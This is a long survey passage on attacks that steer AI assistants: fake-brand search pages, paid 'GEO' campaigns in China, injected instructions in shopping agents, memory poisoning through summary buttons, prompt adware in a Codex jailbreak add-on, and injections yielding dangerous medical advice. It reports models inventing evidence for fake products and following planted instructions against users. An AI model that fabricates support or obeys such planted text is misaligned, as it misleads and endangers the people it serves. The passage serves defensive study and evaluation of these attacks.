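Defenders may worry more about the persuasion-only results in Paeng's experiment than about the injections. Sonnet's rate rose from 26% to 70% when the document contained exaggeration but no command. Luo and Chen studied this problem on a larger scale with FORGE, a benchmark whose false pages contain no instructions.

They chose 225 real products in 15 categories, from phones to restaurants, and saved ten search results for each. In the main test they took the top three pages and replaced the most prominent real brand with an invented one. Everything else, including the web address and the reviewer's praise, stayed the same. They then asked 12 models for recommendations and counted how often the invented brand appeared:

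fooled rate = |F| / (|M| × |P|)

Here |M| is the number of models, |P| is the number of products, and |F| is the number of model–product pairs in which the answer named the fake brand. With 12 models and 225 products, there were 2,700 pairs. The models named the fake brand in 1,154 of them, so the overall fooled rate was 42.7%.

Because the brands did not exist, they appeared in none of the 275 answers based on unaltered pages and in only 5 of the 1,680 answers that used no pages. Of the fooled models' answers that mentioned a fake, 99% included it in the numbered list of recommendations rather than warning against it, and 57% put it first.

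Every model recommended fake products, at rates from 13.3% for Gemini 3 Flash to 73.8% for the worst open-weights model (one that anyone can download). Larger models were not necessarily safer. Gemini 3.1 Pro recommended fakes about three times as often as Gemini 3 Flash. An English version of the test with three product categories gave similar results, with eight of the 12 models within 10 percentage points of their Chinese rates.

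Models recommended a fake restaurant in 82% of cases, but a fake phone or computer in 23%. They did better in product categories where different models, without being given any web pages, tended to name the same real brands. This suggests that a model with firm knowledge of a market is harder to mislead. The pattern is awkward for users, who are more likely to need help choosing a restaurant in an unfamiliar city than naming a phone manufacturer.

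#### How many pages, and where

A single altered page could get a fake product recommended if it was the first search result. Luo and Chen tested this on six open-weights models with phones, appliances and accessories. The two most vulnerable models recommended the fake product in 27% of cases. When the same page ranked second to tenth, the rate was 1–4%. Models had resisted best in a group of categories that included these three, so one page may do more harm for restaurants or supplements. User-generated pages are also most common in first place, which makes that position an unusually good target for attackers.

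Altering more pages raised the rate almost steadily, and with three altered pages some models recommended the fake more than half the time.

FORGE makes the attacker's job somewhat easier. An altered page replaces a real product with a fake one but keeps the ranking and detailed praise that the real product earned. An actual seller would have to write a convincing page and get it to the top of the search results. However, Luo and Chen did not look for the most effective wording, and pages they wrote from scratch fooled 11 of the 12 models more often than the brand swap did. Adding a paragraph about the fake product to an otherwise honest page was the least effective method.

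#### Reasoning and invented praise

Many models can write out intermediate reasoning before they answer. Luo and Chen tested two small open-weights models on the same products with this reasoning turned on and off. Turning it on raised the fooled rate by 18 points on Qwen3.5-9B and 9 points on GLM-4.6V-Flash.

However, when a model mentioned the fake and then rejected it, its recorded reasoning was about six times as long as when it was fooled. A model that reasons briefly may consider the planted evidence without checking it properly, though doubt could also cause the longer reasoning. The records cover only two small models, which are too few to establish how the largest models behave.

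Fooled models also made up supporting evidence. Claude Opus 4.7 and DeepSeek V4 Pro wrote that a fake brand of screen protector was often recommended by technical communities or had survived repeated drop tests, though the altered pages said neither. Phrases of this kind were 1.5 to 11 times as common in answers from fooled models as in answers from models that resisted. Users who read the reasons to judge the recommendation may therefore become more confident in a product that does not exist.

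#### What ordinary sales language is worth

Sellers of existing brands can also profit from steering recommendations. In *A Cue's Hidden Price*, Buecheler, Berbeglia and Guo (2026) showed models pairs of matched headphones or coffee machines and added one sentence to one product's description, such as a claim that thousands of customers had chosen it. They then raised that product's price until the model chose it only half the time. They call this increase the sentence's price-equivalent.

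Products described with any one of six types of sentence won at least 95% of choices when prices were equal, so the six types looked almost equally strong by success rate alone. Their price-equivalents, meaning the price increases at which the product still won half the time, ranged from 1.6% to 21.4%. At the upper end, a $100 product could be priced at about $121.

Some of this influence is reasonable, because high sales are evidence that buyers like a product. But one of the strongest effects came from framing the same fact differently, with one listing giving the share of buyers who kept the product and the other the share who returned it. The models also had no way to check whether any claim was true. Chu and Hou found that authority-style language, including invented clinical evidence, could offset a rival skincare product's 0.17-star advantage in customer ratings.

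### Four defences and their cost to honest products

Luo and Chen tested four defences against the altered pages.

| Defence | Effect on fake recommendations | Cost to honest products |
|---|---|---|
| Tell the model to be wary of unfamiliar brands and look for agreement between sources | Fooled rate rose by 10.5 points on average | No benefit to set against any cost |
| Keep a brand only if the model could have named it without reading any pages | Removed 95% | Removed 62–79% of legitimate recommendations |
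| Keep a brand only if at least four of the ten pages mention it | Removed 90% | Removed 52–73% of legitimate recommendations |
| Put editorial pages first and user-generated pages last | Removed 17% | Removed none |

The warning failed worst on closed models, which only their developers can run. They were fooled more often with the warning, by 24 points on average and by 44 for Gemini 3.1 Pro. Luo and Chen think the warning, much like reasoning, makes a model consider a name it would otherwise have passed over. Another possible explanation is that the warning told models to value agreement between sources, and the altered pages agreed with one another.

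The second defence relies on what the model learned in training, so it would tend to reject a good product from a new company. It also discards most of what a web search adds, which leaves little reason to search. The third defence is similarly biased against small brands with little coverage. Its threshold was only just above the number of altered pages, so its 90% success rate would probably fall if more pages were altered.

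Luo and Chen tried reordering the pages on six open-weights models. It helped all six, cutting the average fooled rate from 50.4% to 42.1%. It removed no honest products from the list, although in practice it could push down a small business whose only reviews are on forums. It is the most usable of the four defenses, but it removed far fewer fakes than either rule that deletes brands from the answer.

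Defences against prompt injection would not help here, because false evidence remains after instructions are removed. Some systems isolate retrieved text so that it cannot control an assistant's actions, but the assistant still has to use the product information in that text to make recommendations.

A better defence would have to test the claims themselves. For example, an assistant could check whether a brand appears in a company register or an established retailer's catalogue. This check, which Luo and Chen did not try, would catch an invented brand but not fake praise for a poor product that exists.

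### The trade in AI recommendations

Companies were selling this kind of manipulation in China before Luo and Chen measured it. On 15 March 2026 the state broadcaster CCTV showed an investigation on the 315 Gala, its annual consumer rights programme. According to China Media Project's *ai poisoning* (2026), an industry insider working with CCTV used software called the Liqing GEO Optimization System, which was sold openly on a shopping site. The insider invented a smartwatch, the Apollo-9, and had the software generate specifications, customer reviews and endorsements from nonexistent experts. TechRepublic's *China Probe* adds that the system automatically published large volumes of such material, including fake industry rankings.

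Within hours, a popular chatbot was recommending the watch, and three days later several chatbots were. The material included nonsensical marketing terms. The Star's *When ‘poisoned’ AI chatbots recommend fake products to Chinese consumers* (2026) notes that users were in effect reading advertisements without knowing it.

*Chinese Watchdogs Vow to Crack Down on Consumer Rights Breaches* (Zhang, 2026) reports that the next day, the national market regulator promised enforcement against the violations shown on the programme. *Experts raise alarm on AI data poisoning* (Cheng, 2026) describes warnings from officials and experts about "data poisoning", which usually means corrupting the data from which a model learns. But a chatbot that changes its recommendations within hours has almost certainly retrieved new pages, since retraining a model takes much longer.

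Lian Yunbo, of the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, makes the same distinction in Beijing Youth Daily's *一则AI推荐答案背后的信息博弈* (2026). Lian compares the practice to giving the AI a reference room stocked with doctored material. If many documents repeat a claim in a tidy format, the model may present it as consensus.

Beijing Youth Daily found in June that the trade had survived the exposure and had even gained publicity from it. Sellers who used to offer to influence a model's answers now spoke of "source management" or of improving how accurately models understood a brand. According to Wang Dingtao, who follows the industry for a trade association, the provider usually agrees with the client on which assistants to target and which questions customers are likely to ask, then prepares articles about the product and chooses where to publish them. The clients are often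 smaller brands that cannot afford major advertising, or makers of high-margin health products, cosmetics and appliances. Supplements and skincare were also among the categories in which the FORGE models did badly.

To show that the campaign worked, the provider asks the assistant about the product before and after it, and counts the job as done if the brand appears only afterwards. This is weak evidence, because answers vary between runs and search results change for other reasons, so some clients are probably paying for mentions they would have received anyway.

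AI companies have a commercial reason to clean up their results, since users will leave an assistant that repeats advertising. On 17 October 2026 the Chinese developer DeepSeek opened its search service to other developers and promised to filter out GEO manipulation. Xunkong (2026) points out in *留给GEO的时间不多了 AI推荐需更可信* that announcing a filter does not prove it can recognise every manipulation.

Assistants also send shoppers to bad sellers without any known injection. Landymore (2026), in *AI Chatbots Won’t Stop Recommending Scam Websites to People Trying to Shop*, reports that the company Podqi tested assistants with questions about 151 brands. Perplexity showed risky shops, such as sites impersonating real retailers, in 15% of its answers, ChatGPT in 8% and Gemini in 4%. Of the answers that showed a risky shop, 57% recommended it and 9% warned against it. Ordinary search failures may explain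 much of this, so a fraudulent shop in an answer is not by itself a sign of prompt injection.

### Assistants that buy

Some assistants now complete purchases themselves, which removes the user's chance to question a recommendation before paying. An attacker can also plant a biased preference in an assistant's memory, where it could affect later purchases without another web page. In September 2026, a group of global banks warned that shopping agents could expose card details and weaken payment security (Revell, 2026, *Banks warn AI shopping agents could increase risk of scams*). Retailers disagree about how much access to give these agents, and Amazon blocks those from outside companies, according to PYMNTS's *AI Agents Knock. Retailers Decide How Wide to Open the Door* (2026).

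Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Who Pays the Price?*, tested two agent programs, BrowserUse and NanoBrowser, in a working copy of an online shop with no real customers or money. Each program ran on GPT-5 or Gemini 2.5 Flash. The attacker could write only what a reviewer or seller normally can, such as reviews, ratings and product details. Across a range of goals, including stealing personal information and cancelling orders, planted instructions succeeded in 42–69% of runs, depending on the combination of program and model.

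For purchases, the attack worked best when it stayed close to what the user wanted.

| What the injection requested | Success, BrowserUse | Success, NanoBrowser | User's task disrupted (BrowserUse / NanoBrowser) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Buying a product in the same category | 71% | 79% | 13% / 8% |
| Buying a product in another category | 31% | 28% | 10% / 13% |
| Something other than a purchase | 6% | 28% | 28% / 49% |

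A user who asked for a kettle would usually get a kettle, so checking that the agent had finished its task would not reveal the attack. Wang and colleagues call this "stealthy parasitism". Even without an injection, an agent might sometimes choose the attacker's product from the right category, so the injection may not account for all of the 71% and 79%.

Agents that navigate shops more reliably may be more exposed to planted instructions, unless they also become better at resisting them. The attack succeeded in 71% of runs when BrowserUse had to complete the whole shopping task, and in 97% when the agent started directly at the planted instruction. Judging by the records of the runs, many attacks on the whole task failed only because the agent went wrong before reaching the instruction.

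False claims in images can also influence agents' choices. In a small test with three sizes of a Diet Pepsi pack, the researchers added false promotional claims to the image of the least popular one. The agents then chose that pack 77% of the time, up from 10%. When a low customer rating appeared beside it, they chose it 23% of the time, still more than double the original rate.

GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash both date from 2025, but a November 2026 test of nine models suggests that the problem persists and varies widely by model. In 6,156 simulated Christmas shopping trips, the models bought an obviously fake deal 37% of the time (Manic, 2026, *AI Shopping Agents Bought A Fake Deal 37% Of The Time*). Claude Opus never bought it, but Claude Opus 4.7 was one of the models that invented praise for the fake screen protector in FORGE. A model that rejects an obvious fake may therefore still accept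 a plausible one.

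## Planting lasting preferences in an assistant's memory

Memory poisoning plants a false fact or standing instruction in an assistant's long-term memory, where it can affect later conversations without another search.

### How assistants save and recall notes

Assistants such as Copilot and ChatGPT keep notes between conversations. According to Microsoft, these notes include the user's preferences, details of past work, and explicit rules, such as always citing sources. Some agents also save procedures, which are lists of steps for repeating a task.

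Assistants can save notes without the user asking. *From Untrusted Input to Trusted Memory* (Dash, Ge and colleagues, 2026) identifies four events that can trigger a save, and an outsider can influence each of them.

| What triggers the save | What determines the note's content | How an outsider can influence it |
|---|---|---|
| An instruction to remember something | The instruction | Putting such an instruction in a page or email |
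| A developer's standing rule to save useful information | The model's judgement of what is useful | Presenting a false claim as a useful fact |
| The context fills up or the session ends, so the model condenses the conversation | The model's summary | Repeating a claim so that it seems important |
| The agent finishes a task it may need to repeat | The model's record of the steps | Adding a step to the task |

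Only the first route needs a command. On the second, ordinary content pollution can become a lasting memory.

In some assistants, including ChatGPT, the model decides when to save a note. In others, a separate program reads the conversation afterwards and selects what to keep. Pulipaka, Hlebik and colleagues (2026) point out in *Hidden in Memory* that the second design makes it harder to stop an attack as it happens, because the assistant has already processed the hostile text by the time the program runs.

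When the user makes a request, the software typically looks for stored notes on a similar subject and adds them to the context. A planted note about kettles would therefore have no effect until the user asks about kettles. *Trojan Hippo* (Piet, Das and colleagues, 2026) describes an attack that exploits this delay. A single email plants a note that stays dormant until the user discusses a subject such as money or health, and the note then causes the agent to leak private data.

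The assistant usually cannot tell where a note came from. Dash and colleagues found no robust way for current systems to track the origin of stored entries, which the model then treats as trusted knowledge. A note that the user prefers a certain brand looks the same to the assistant whether it came from the user or from the brand's website. *MEMORY Wins All* (2026) states that such a note affects every request that recalls it, for as long as the note exists.

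### Microsoft's study of "Summarize with AI" buttons

In February 2026 Microsoft reported that companies were already trying to plant such notes, a practice it named AI Recommendation Poisoning. Most major assistants accept links that contain a prewritten request, and many websites use these links for "Summarize with AI" buttons. The companies wrote requests that asked for a summary and also told the assistant to remember the company as a trusted source.

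The website's owner writes the request, but it arrives as the user's own message. Training a model to ignore commands in web pages does not help, because models are supposed to follow what users type. Microsoft describes the link both as filling in the assistant's input box and as running automatically. If the user still has to press "send", they have a chance to read the request first.

Microsoft's researchers examined links to AI assistants in 60 days of email traffic. They found 50 distinct requests of this kind from 31 companies in 14 industries, including health, finance, legal services and recipe sites. In the most aggressive requests, companies tried to save whole passages of advertising copy, with product features and selling points. One company's web address was easy to confuse with that of a well-known site, and another company sold security products.

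All 31 were real businesses, not criminal gangs, and they needed little technical skill. Microsoft traced the practice to ready-made tools such as CiteMET, a free package of code for adding the buttons to a website. Search Engine Journal's article *Microsoft* names another, AI Share URL Creator, which generates the links on a web page. The tools' promoters called the technique an "SEO growth hack for LLMs". Shared tools would also explain why companies in unrelated industries used similar wording.

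#### From a click to a recommendation

Microsoft demonstrated the attack with an invented website, ProductivityHub. When a user clicks the summary button on an article, the assistant opens with the request already written, and a new entry appears in its memory. According to The Decoder, the entry was dated 29 January 2026 and filed under "Interests". It recorded that the assistant had summarised an article and treated ProductivityHub as the user's preferred source of productivity advice.

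The request for the status came from the website, not the user, but the assistant recorded it as the user's choice. A user checking the list months later could easily mistake the entry for something they had once said.

Microsoft gives a hypothetical case in which a company's finance chief clicks a summary button on a blog and forgets about it. Weeks later, the finance chief asks the assistant to compare cloud computing providers. The note saved by that click names one provider as the best for large companies, so the assistant recommends it in a detailed analysis, and the company signs a contract worth millions.

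#### What the study leaves open

Microsoft showed that clicking a link could create a memory in an assistant, but not that the memory changed a real decision. Microsoft does not report how many people clicked the links, how often an assistant saved the memory, or how much the assistant's later advice changed. It says only that the results varied between assistants and over time, and that it could no longer reproduce several previously reported behaviours in Copilot.

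A tester could measure the bias by asking the same question many times on two accounts that differ only in the planted note. The size of the effect probably depends on what the note says. A note that calls one cloud provider the best gives the assistant a direct answer to a buyer's question, while a note that calls a blog a trusted source may only change which pages the assistant cites. Microsoft suggests that the second kind of note might also lead the assistant to trust comments that strangers post on the same site.

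The count of 31 companies is also hard to interpret. It covers links that appeared in email, so it would exclude a button that existed only on a website. Microsoft also does not say how many emails or harmless summary links it examined.

### Where promotion becomes deception

Similar buttons were still in use in August 2026, when Security Arsenal (2026) described them on product comparison pages. One of two examples in Reflectiz's *AI Recommendation Poisoning* is a company that sells software for managing website visitors' consent. It put summary buttons for four assistants across its blog. Without asking for visitors' consent, the buttons also told the assistant to mark the site as a source of expertise for future use.

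The other company sells web security software. On its comparison pages, it invited readers to ask an AI rather than take its word. The button for the assistant Grok sent a prompt with instructions to rely only on the company's own page and to save the company as a trusted source on security. Readers who wanted a second opinion got the company's own, and the assistant's later advice to them may have been biased too.

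Reflectiz accepts flattering or leading questions in such links as aggressive marketing. One of its examples is a payment company's button with a question about how the company makes instant international transfers possible. In its view, a link becomes poisoning when it permanently changes the assistant's memory without the user's knowledge or consent.

That is a reasonable line, but the practice is deceptive because a button labeled "Summarize" also saves a preference without saying so, not because the preference lasts. The page for TechRadar's *Experts find AI agents can be tricked into 'remembering' fake facts* also invites readers to set a lasting preference, by adding TechRadar as a preferred source on Google, but that button is clearly labeled. By the same test, the security company's button was already deceptive before the assistant saved anything, because it was presented as a way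 to get an independent view but restricted the assistant to the company's own page.

Reflectiz sells software that monitors websites for such links, so it has an interest in presenting the problem as widespread, and it does not say how many sites it checked. It also says that some WordPress plugins now include these buttons, and that others compare clicks on them with later visits from AI companies' crawlers. Search Engine Journal said it was unclear whether AI companies would treat the practice as a breach of their rules.

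### Saves that need no click

*Beyond Prompt Injection* (Faizan), from the security company Forcepoint, gives an example of an assistant reading a hostile page while doing something else. A company's travel assistant visits a page of travel advice, where text hidden from human visitors names a fake agency as the official provider for emergency bookings. The assistant saves this as a useful fact. A month later, the user's flight is cancelled and the assistant recommends the fake agency.

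This is a threat model, a description of how an attack could work, and the month's delay is part of the hypothetical scenario. Faizan includes a short simulation, but it contains no language model. Its "vulnerable agent" is a program written to save any text that matches certain phrases, so its failure doesn't show how often real assistants would save the note.

TechRadar cites MINJA, an earlier experiment with real models in which the attacker submitted ordinary-looking queries to an agent. The attacker got false records into the agent's memory more than 95% of the time, and the attack succeeded more than 70% of the time. However, the conditions were idealised, according to a later paper.

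### Prompt adware

Many agents also load files of standing instructions at the start of every session, whatever the user asks. Check Point's *Prompt Adware* (November 2026) named the practice of altering these files for commercial gain. It was based on the case of Haiou, a free add-on for Codex, OpenAI's coding agent.

Haiou was mainly a toolkit for jailbreaking Codex, and its users installed it themselves. It also changed the agent's global instructions so that a greeting such as "hello" produced an advert for a gateway, a paid service that passes requests to AI models. The Hacker News' *Researchers Uncover Prompt Adware Hidden in OpenAI Codex Jailbreak Toolkit* (2026) reports that Check Point thinks the free jailbreak was probably meant to attract customers to the gateway. The likely customers were people in mainland China who wanted to use Western coding assistants, since Codex is not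 officially available there.

Haiou appeared on the code-sharing site GitHub on 10 July 2026. By early November, 403 users had starred (bookmarked) it and 77 had copied it. Another program, Codex-X, included it, so some people may have installed Haiou without choosing to. These figures do not measure how many people saw the advert.

Drimel (2026) writes in *Hidden AI instructions could create a new enterprise security risk* that Check Point found no sign that Haiou stole company data or that the gateway was malicious. The developer had apparently also experimented with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. In Check Point's test, Claude Code recognised the injection and refused to follow it.

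An advert that appears whenever someone types "hello" is easy to notice. Drimel is more concerned that the same method could quietly bias technical advice, for example towards a particular supplier. Security software may overlook such a change because it is ordinary text in a settings file rather than a suspicious program.

*Bad Memory* (2026) planted a rule in an agent's instruction files to recommend an American Express card in every answer about finance. Claude Opus 4.7 noticed that the rule was in the wrong file, contradicted another rule requiring neutrality between brands, and used the emphatic wording typical of injections. It refused to follow the rule but left the user to delete it, so the rule remained for later sessions, in which a different model might obey it. In another example, GPT-5.2 moved a planted instruction to a different file.

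### How often poisoning works, and how long it lasts

A planted note affects advice only if the assistant saves it, later retrieves it and then acts on it. Failure at any of these stages stops the attack, so the chance of overall success is

P(saved) × P(retrieved, if saved) × P(used, if retrieved)

If an attack had three stages and each worked 80% of the time, the whole attack would work about 51% of the time. A high rate of saving planted preferences to memory can therefore make the attack look more dangerous than it is.

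Pulipaka and colleagues measured the stages separately. They paired documents from 15 sources, such as news articles, legal filings and code, with false memories about the user, making 700 pairs. They then asked assistants to process each document with an injection in it, and counted an attack as successful only if the assistant saved a note with the intended meaning. The success rate reached 99.8% on GPT-5.5 and 95% on Kimi K2.6, an open-weights model.

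Claude Sonnet 4.6 was far more resistant, saving only 15 (7.5%) of the 200 false memories meant to change an agent's actions.

To test the later stages, the researchers started new conversations without the original document. Once an agent had retrieved a false memory, it took the attacker's intended action in 60–89% of tests, depending on the model. In tests with a separate memory program, the whole attack succeeded 41.0–73.9% of the time when the false memory was meant to influence conversation, such as a preference for a brand of drink.

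These figures probably overstate what a typical company achieves with a summary button, because the researchers used a second model to find wording that worked well. But their injections were inside documents, where a model has some reason to treat them as untrusted, whereas a button's request arrives as the user's message. The figures therefore cannot substitute for the success rate missing from Microsoft's study.

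Dash and colleagues tested two agents, OpenClaw and Hermes, with six kinds of attack. On average, 50.46% of the attacks got the planted content saved, and the retrieval rate was 41.05%. Agents that saved and consulted notes more readily were easier to poison, which is a problem for developers because the same readiness makes memory useful.

#### Measuring duration in sessions

In *MemoryDojo*, Yang, Bullwinkel and colleagues (2026) followed planted text over a longer period, giving agents sequences of up to 60 tasks involving email, travel, banking and workplace chat. Each task was a separate session with a fresh context, so only the memory could carry the attack forward. The attacker's only action was to place text in the result of one tool call.

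The researchers used two measures of later influence:

behavioural reach = runs with at least one later success ÷ all runs

task-level reach = later sessions with a success ÷ all later sessions

Suppose a tester makes ten runs, each with 20 sessions after the planting, and the planted preference affects one session in each of five runs. The behavioural reach is 50%, but the task-level reach is 5 out of 200, or 2.5%. Behavioural reach shows what share of users the attack would affect at all, and task-level reach shows what share of all users' advice it would affect.

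All five memory systems in the study were susceptible, but the later effects varied substantially by system. Tailoring the attack to the memory system increased its success by roughly 2% to 31%. In some sequences, the researchers first filled the memory with an average of 48 harmless conversations to test how well planted text works among many legitimate notes.

A planted note may stay in memory, which Yang and colleagues call persistence, and its text may also spread to other notes, which they call propagation. If an agent follows a planted preference and then saves a record of what it did, that record also contains the preference. The attack can then continue after the user deletes the original note.

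Sixty sessions might take one person a few days and another a year, so the study's session count can't be converted into weeks or months. A note lasts until the user deletes it or the software rewrites, merges or discards it.

### Stopping, tracing and removing planted notes

Microsoft says it protects Copilot and its Azure AI services by filtering known injection patterns, separating users' instructions from outside content, letting users control saved memories, and monitoring for new attacks. It gives no figures for how many planted notes these measures stop. As evidence of improvement, it says that some earlier attacks no longer work.

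#### Asking before saving

An assistant could show the user each proposed note and wait for approval. Faizan recommends this when a new note contradicts an old one, for instance by naming a different official travel agency. People would soon tire of frequent requests and approve them without reading. Dash and colleagues also describe attacks that treat a user's routine "yes" to something else as permission to save a note. A useful confirmation request would therefore have to appear outside the conversation and show the exact note and its source.

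#### Refusing saves prompted by outside content

A stricter rule would allow only the user to create memories. It would block the travel page's false fact, but also some useful notes, such as a deadline the assistant finds in a contract. Claude Sonnet 4.6's results suggest that a model can refuse most planted saves, though they do not show whether this was due to its training, its memory tool or something else. Pulipaka and colleagues found that some defences reduced the number of false memories saved but did not work reliably across models or against adaptive attacks.

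The rule also fails against summary buttons unless the software distinguishes a request that the user typed from one that came with a link. An assistant could disable saving to memory for any request that arrives through a link. Users would lose very little, since few need a stranger's link to set their preferences. Microsoft's list of safeguards does not include this restriction.

#### Recording where a note came from

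Faizan proposes storing each note with its source, its date, whether the user confirmed it, and a risk score. The score rises by 30 points for language about future behaviour, 30 for an unfamiliar company or contact, 40 for a contradiction and 20 for a sensitive subject such as payments. The software would reject high-scoring notes, isolate them or ask the user about them.

Forcepoint has not published a test of the scheme on a real assistant, and its sample program would block many honest notes. The program adds 25 points to a note's score if the user has not confirmed the note and another 25 if it contains a common word such as "support" or "booking". Those 50 points are enough for the program to reject the note. A false statement about a kettle, with no contact details or request to remember it, could score lower than an airline's real helpline.

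Recording the source would be useful even without the score, because a user who sees that a "preference" came from the brand's own website can judge it immediately. But the software must keep that record when it condenses several notes into one, and it must label a request from a summary button as coming from a link.

#### Review and deletion

Copilot users can view their saved memories, delete individual entries or turn memory off. Microsoft says most assistants have settings for viewing memories, but TechRadar doubts that many people will look. Those who do may not recognise a planted entry as false if it looks like one of their own preferences, and they may miss copies the agent has since made.

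Microsoft also advises users to ask the assistant to explain a suspicious recommendation and give references. This may expose a planted note, but it is a weak check because, in Luo and Chen's test, models that recommended fake products also invented evidence for them. Reading the stored notes directly is safer.

#### Searching logs for suspicious links

Organisations that use Microsoft's Defender security software can look for these links with searches that Microsoft has published. The searches check emails, Teams messages and records of what employees clicked for links to AI assistants with requests containing words such as "remember", "trusted" or "future". Both requests that Reflectiz quotes contain at least one of these words, so the searches should catch them if the links pass through those channels.

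They would also flag some harmless links, such as one containing a request to summarise an article about the future of energy, and could miss requests that are worded differently. A match in the click records shows that an employee opened the link, but someone still has to check that employee's stored memories to find out whether the assistant saved anything.

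## Unsafe medical advice from injected text

Injected text that changes the treatment an assistant recommends could injure a patient. Microsoft's study found health companies among those planting notes, but the main evidence on medical advice comes from simulated consultations.

### Twelve simulated consultations

In *Vulnerability of Large Language Models to Prompt Injection When Providing Medical Advice* (2025), Lee, Jun and colleagues wrote 12 scenarios in which a patient consults a chatbot, for example about a cough or nausea in pregnancy. They tested three small commercial models: GPT-4o-mini, Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite and Claude 3 Haiku. The six turns of each dialogue covered the complaint, an assessment, a request for treatment, the main recommendation, a question about safety and follow-up advice. At the third turn, their software added an injection to the patient's message. The researchers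 ran every scenario on each model three times with the injection and three times without it, for 108 injected dialogues and 108 controls.

The models gave the unsafe recommendation in 102 of the 108 injected dialogues (94.4%) and in 4 of the 108 controls (3.7%). GPT-4o-mini and Gemini gave it in every injected dialogue, and Claude 3 Haiku gave it in 30 of 36. At the sixth turn, after the patient had asked about safety, the models still gave the unsafe advice in 75 of the 108 injected dialogues. Haiku repeated it least often, in 14 of 36.

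| What the injection promoted | Unsafe advice at turn 4 | Unsafe advice at turn 6 |
|---|---|---|
| Red ginseng, for conditions such as diabetes, cancer and bleeding | 45 of 45 | 41 of 45 |
| Oxycodone, a strong opioid, for coughs, headache and toothache | 33 of 36 | 18 of 36 |
| Thalidomide or methotrexate in pregnancy | 15 of 18 | 11 of 18 |
| Meperidine, an opioid, with an antidepressant that makes it dangerous | 9 of 9 | 5 of 9 |

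The injection accounts for about 22 percentage points of the 50% opioid figure at the sixth turn, because models also gave mildly inappropriate opioid advice in 10 of the 36 control dialogues at that point.

The paper appears to have swapped its results for "extremely high" and "high" harm dialogues. It reports success in 33 of 36 extremely high harm dialogues (91.7%) and 42 of 45 high harm ones. But its list of scenarios puts five in the extremely high group, which makes 45 dialogues, and four in the high group, which makes 36. Each group had three failures, all by Haiku. Those in the extremely high group concerned thalidomide, and those in the high group concerned oxycodone for coughs. The success rate for the most dangerous advice should therefore be 42 of 45, or 93.3%, rather than the 91.7% repeated in the abstract.

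### Why ginseng gets through more easily than thalidomide

In seven scenarios, Lee and colleagues tailored the injection to the patient's situation, presenting ginseng or an opioid as a sensible response to the complaint. In the five most dangerous scenarios, they invented evidence, such as a meta-analysis (a study that pools earlier trials) or an extract from a guideline, and attributed it to a reputable source.

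The two strategies had almost the same success rates, at 60 of 63 and 42 of 45. These rates aren't a fair comparison of the strategies' strength, because the researchers used invented evidence only for drugs that models were more likely to refuse. They report that fitting the patient's situation often failed with those drugs.

Lee and colleagues attribute the difference to the real evidence for each treatment. Some studies weakly support red ginseng, and opioids are a legitimate treatment for pain. A model that recommends either one for the wrong patient is overextending a claim already present in its training data, so its safeguards may not trigger. Thalidomide is notorious for causing birth defects, so a model would recommend it only if there were some apparent reason to disregard the warnings. Supplements were also among the weak categories in FORGE's shopping tests.

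Haiku's protection against banned combinations seems narrow. Haiku refused thalidomide in all three attempts, but the paper's counts imply that it accepted the scenario with methotrexate, another drug that pregnant patients must avoid. Lee and colleagues suspect that some safeguards are triggered by particular words, which would explain the pattern, although three attempts per drug are too few to establish it.

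### The test on larger models

In October 2025 the researchers tested the thalidomide scenario on GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 4.5 Sonnet. This time, simulated browser code inserted hidden instructions before the patient's first message. GPT-5 and Gemini recommended thalidomide in all five attempts, and Claude did in four of five. None of the models recommended it in the control dialogues. In the attempt where Claude refused, it began to follow the injected content and then corrected itself.

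Five successes in five attempts are compatible with a true success rate from about 48% to 100%. The test covered one scenario, and newer models have since replaced all three models tested. The result is worrying because it shows that the leading models of late 2025 could give this advice, but it doesn't show how often they or their successors would.

### Whose message carries the injection

In both experiments, the injected text was inside the patient's own message, as it would be if a malicious browser extension had altered the message before it reached the model. Little marked the text as untrustworthy, so the 94.4% figure is very weak evidence of how often a poisoned web page would succeed. An attacker with that much control over a browser could also rewrite the chatbot's answer on the patient's screen without manipulating the model.

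*MPIB* (Lee, Jang and Choi, 2026) tested 13 open-weights models with injections placed either in the user's question or in a retrieved document, such as a false update to a guideline. A judge model rated the harm in each answer from 0 to 4. The harm reached level 3, which counts as severe, in 64–99% of answers when the injection was in the question and in 2–64% when it was in a document.

Qwen-2.5-72B gave severely harmful answers to 66% of attacks by the first route and 8% by the second, poisoned documents. When moderate harm is also counted, the rates rise to 78% and 53%. Medical training did not help, as the six models tuned for medicine gave severely harmful answers to 22–64% of the document attacks, compared with 2–38% for the general models.

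Part of the gap between the two routes may come from the scoring. The judge gave no usable verdict in 27% of cases, and the researchers counted all of these as harmful. The rates for documents are too low to include even half of these cases, so most must have inflated the rates for injected questions. The two routes also used different medical questions. Still, *DecodingTrust-Agent Platform (DTap)* (2026) likewise found direct attacks on medical agents generally more effective than indirect ones. It also found that newer models did clinical work better but were about as easy to attack.

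Whoever controls the developer's instructions is in a stronger position than the user or the author of a web page. In *Adversarial prompt and fine-tuning attacks threaten medical large language models*, Yang, Jin and colleagues (2025) used about 200 real patient notes to test a medical chatbot whose hidden instructions an attacker had altered. With the altered instructions, GPT-4o recommended a Covid-19 vaccine for 6% of patients, down from 88%, and a dangerous drug combination for 61%, up from 1%. It recommended an MRI scan for 94%, up from 30%.

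With no attack, different models recommended the vaccine for between 8% and 100% of the same patients, so a low rate in a working chatbot would not by itself show that someone had tampered with it.

### False evidence with no instruction

Invented trials can mislead a model even without any instruction about what to recommend. In *Faithfulness vs. Safety*, Mo, Venkatayogi and colleagues (2026) took 203 questions that compare treatments, each with reports of real clinical trials. They replaced the treatment throughout with a made-up word, an unrelated medicine, an ordinary object or a toxic substance. A trial of a blood-pressure drug might become a trial of heroin, with the same favourable results.

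Nine models, including GPT-5-mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash, mostly answered as if the trials were sound. Without the reports, they were more likely to choose "uncertain" for the absurd treatments, so the reports overrode some relevant knowledge. One model reasoned that a SIM card might be a kind of flat material that takes up little space in the body. Telling the models to be sceptical helped only slightly. Even then, no model's rate of "uncertain" answers was more than 13 percentage points higher for the false treatments than for the real ones.

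The wording of the task makes these results look somewhat worse than they are. The questions asked what "these studies" showed, and a model can accurately report a study's result without advising anyone to take heroin. Mo and colleagues acknowledge that people usually want a model to stick to the documents it receives. They object that the answers rarely contained any warning, and a patient who asks a chatbot to summarise the evidence may well take the summary as advice.

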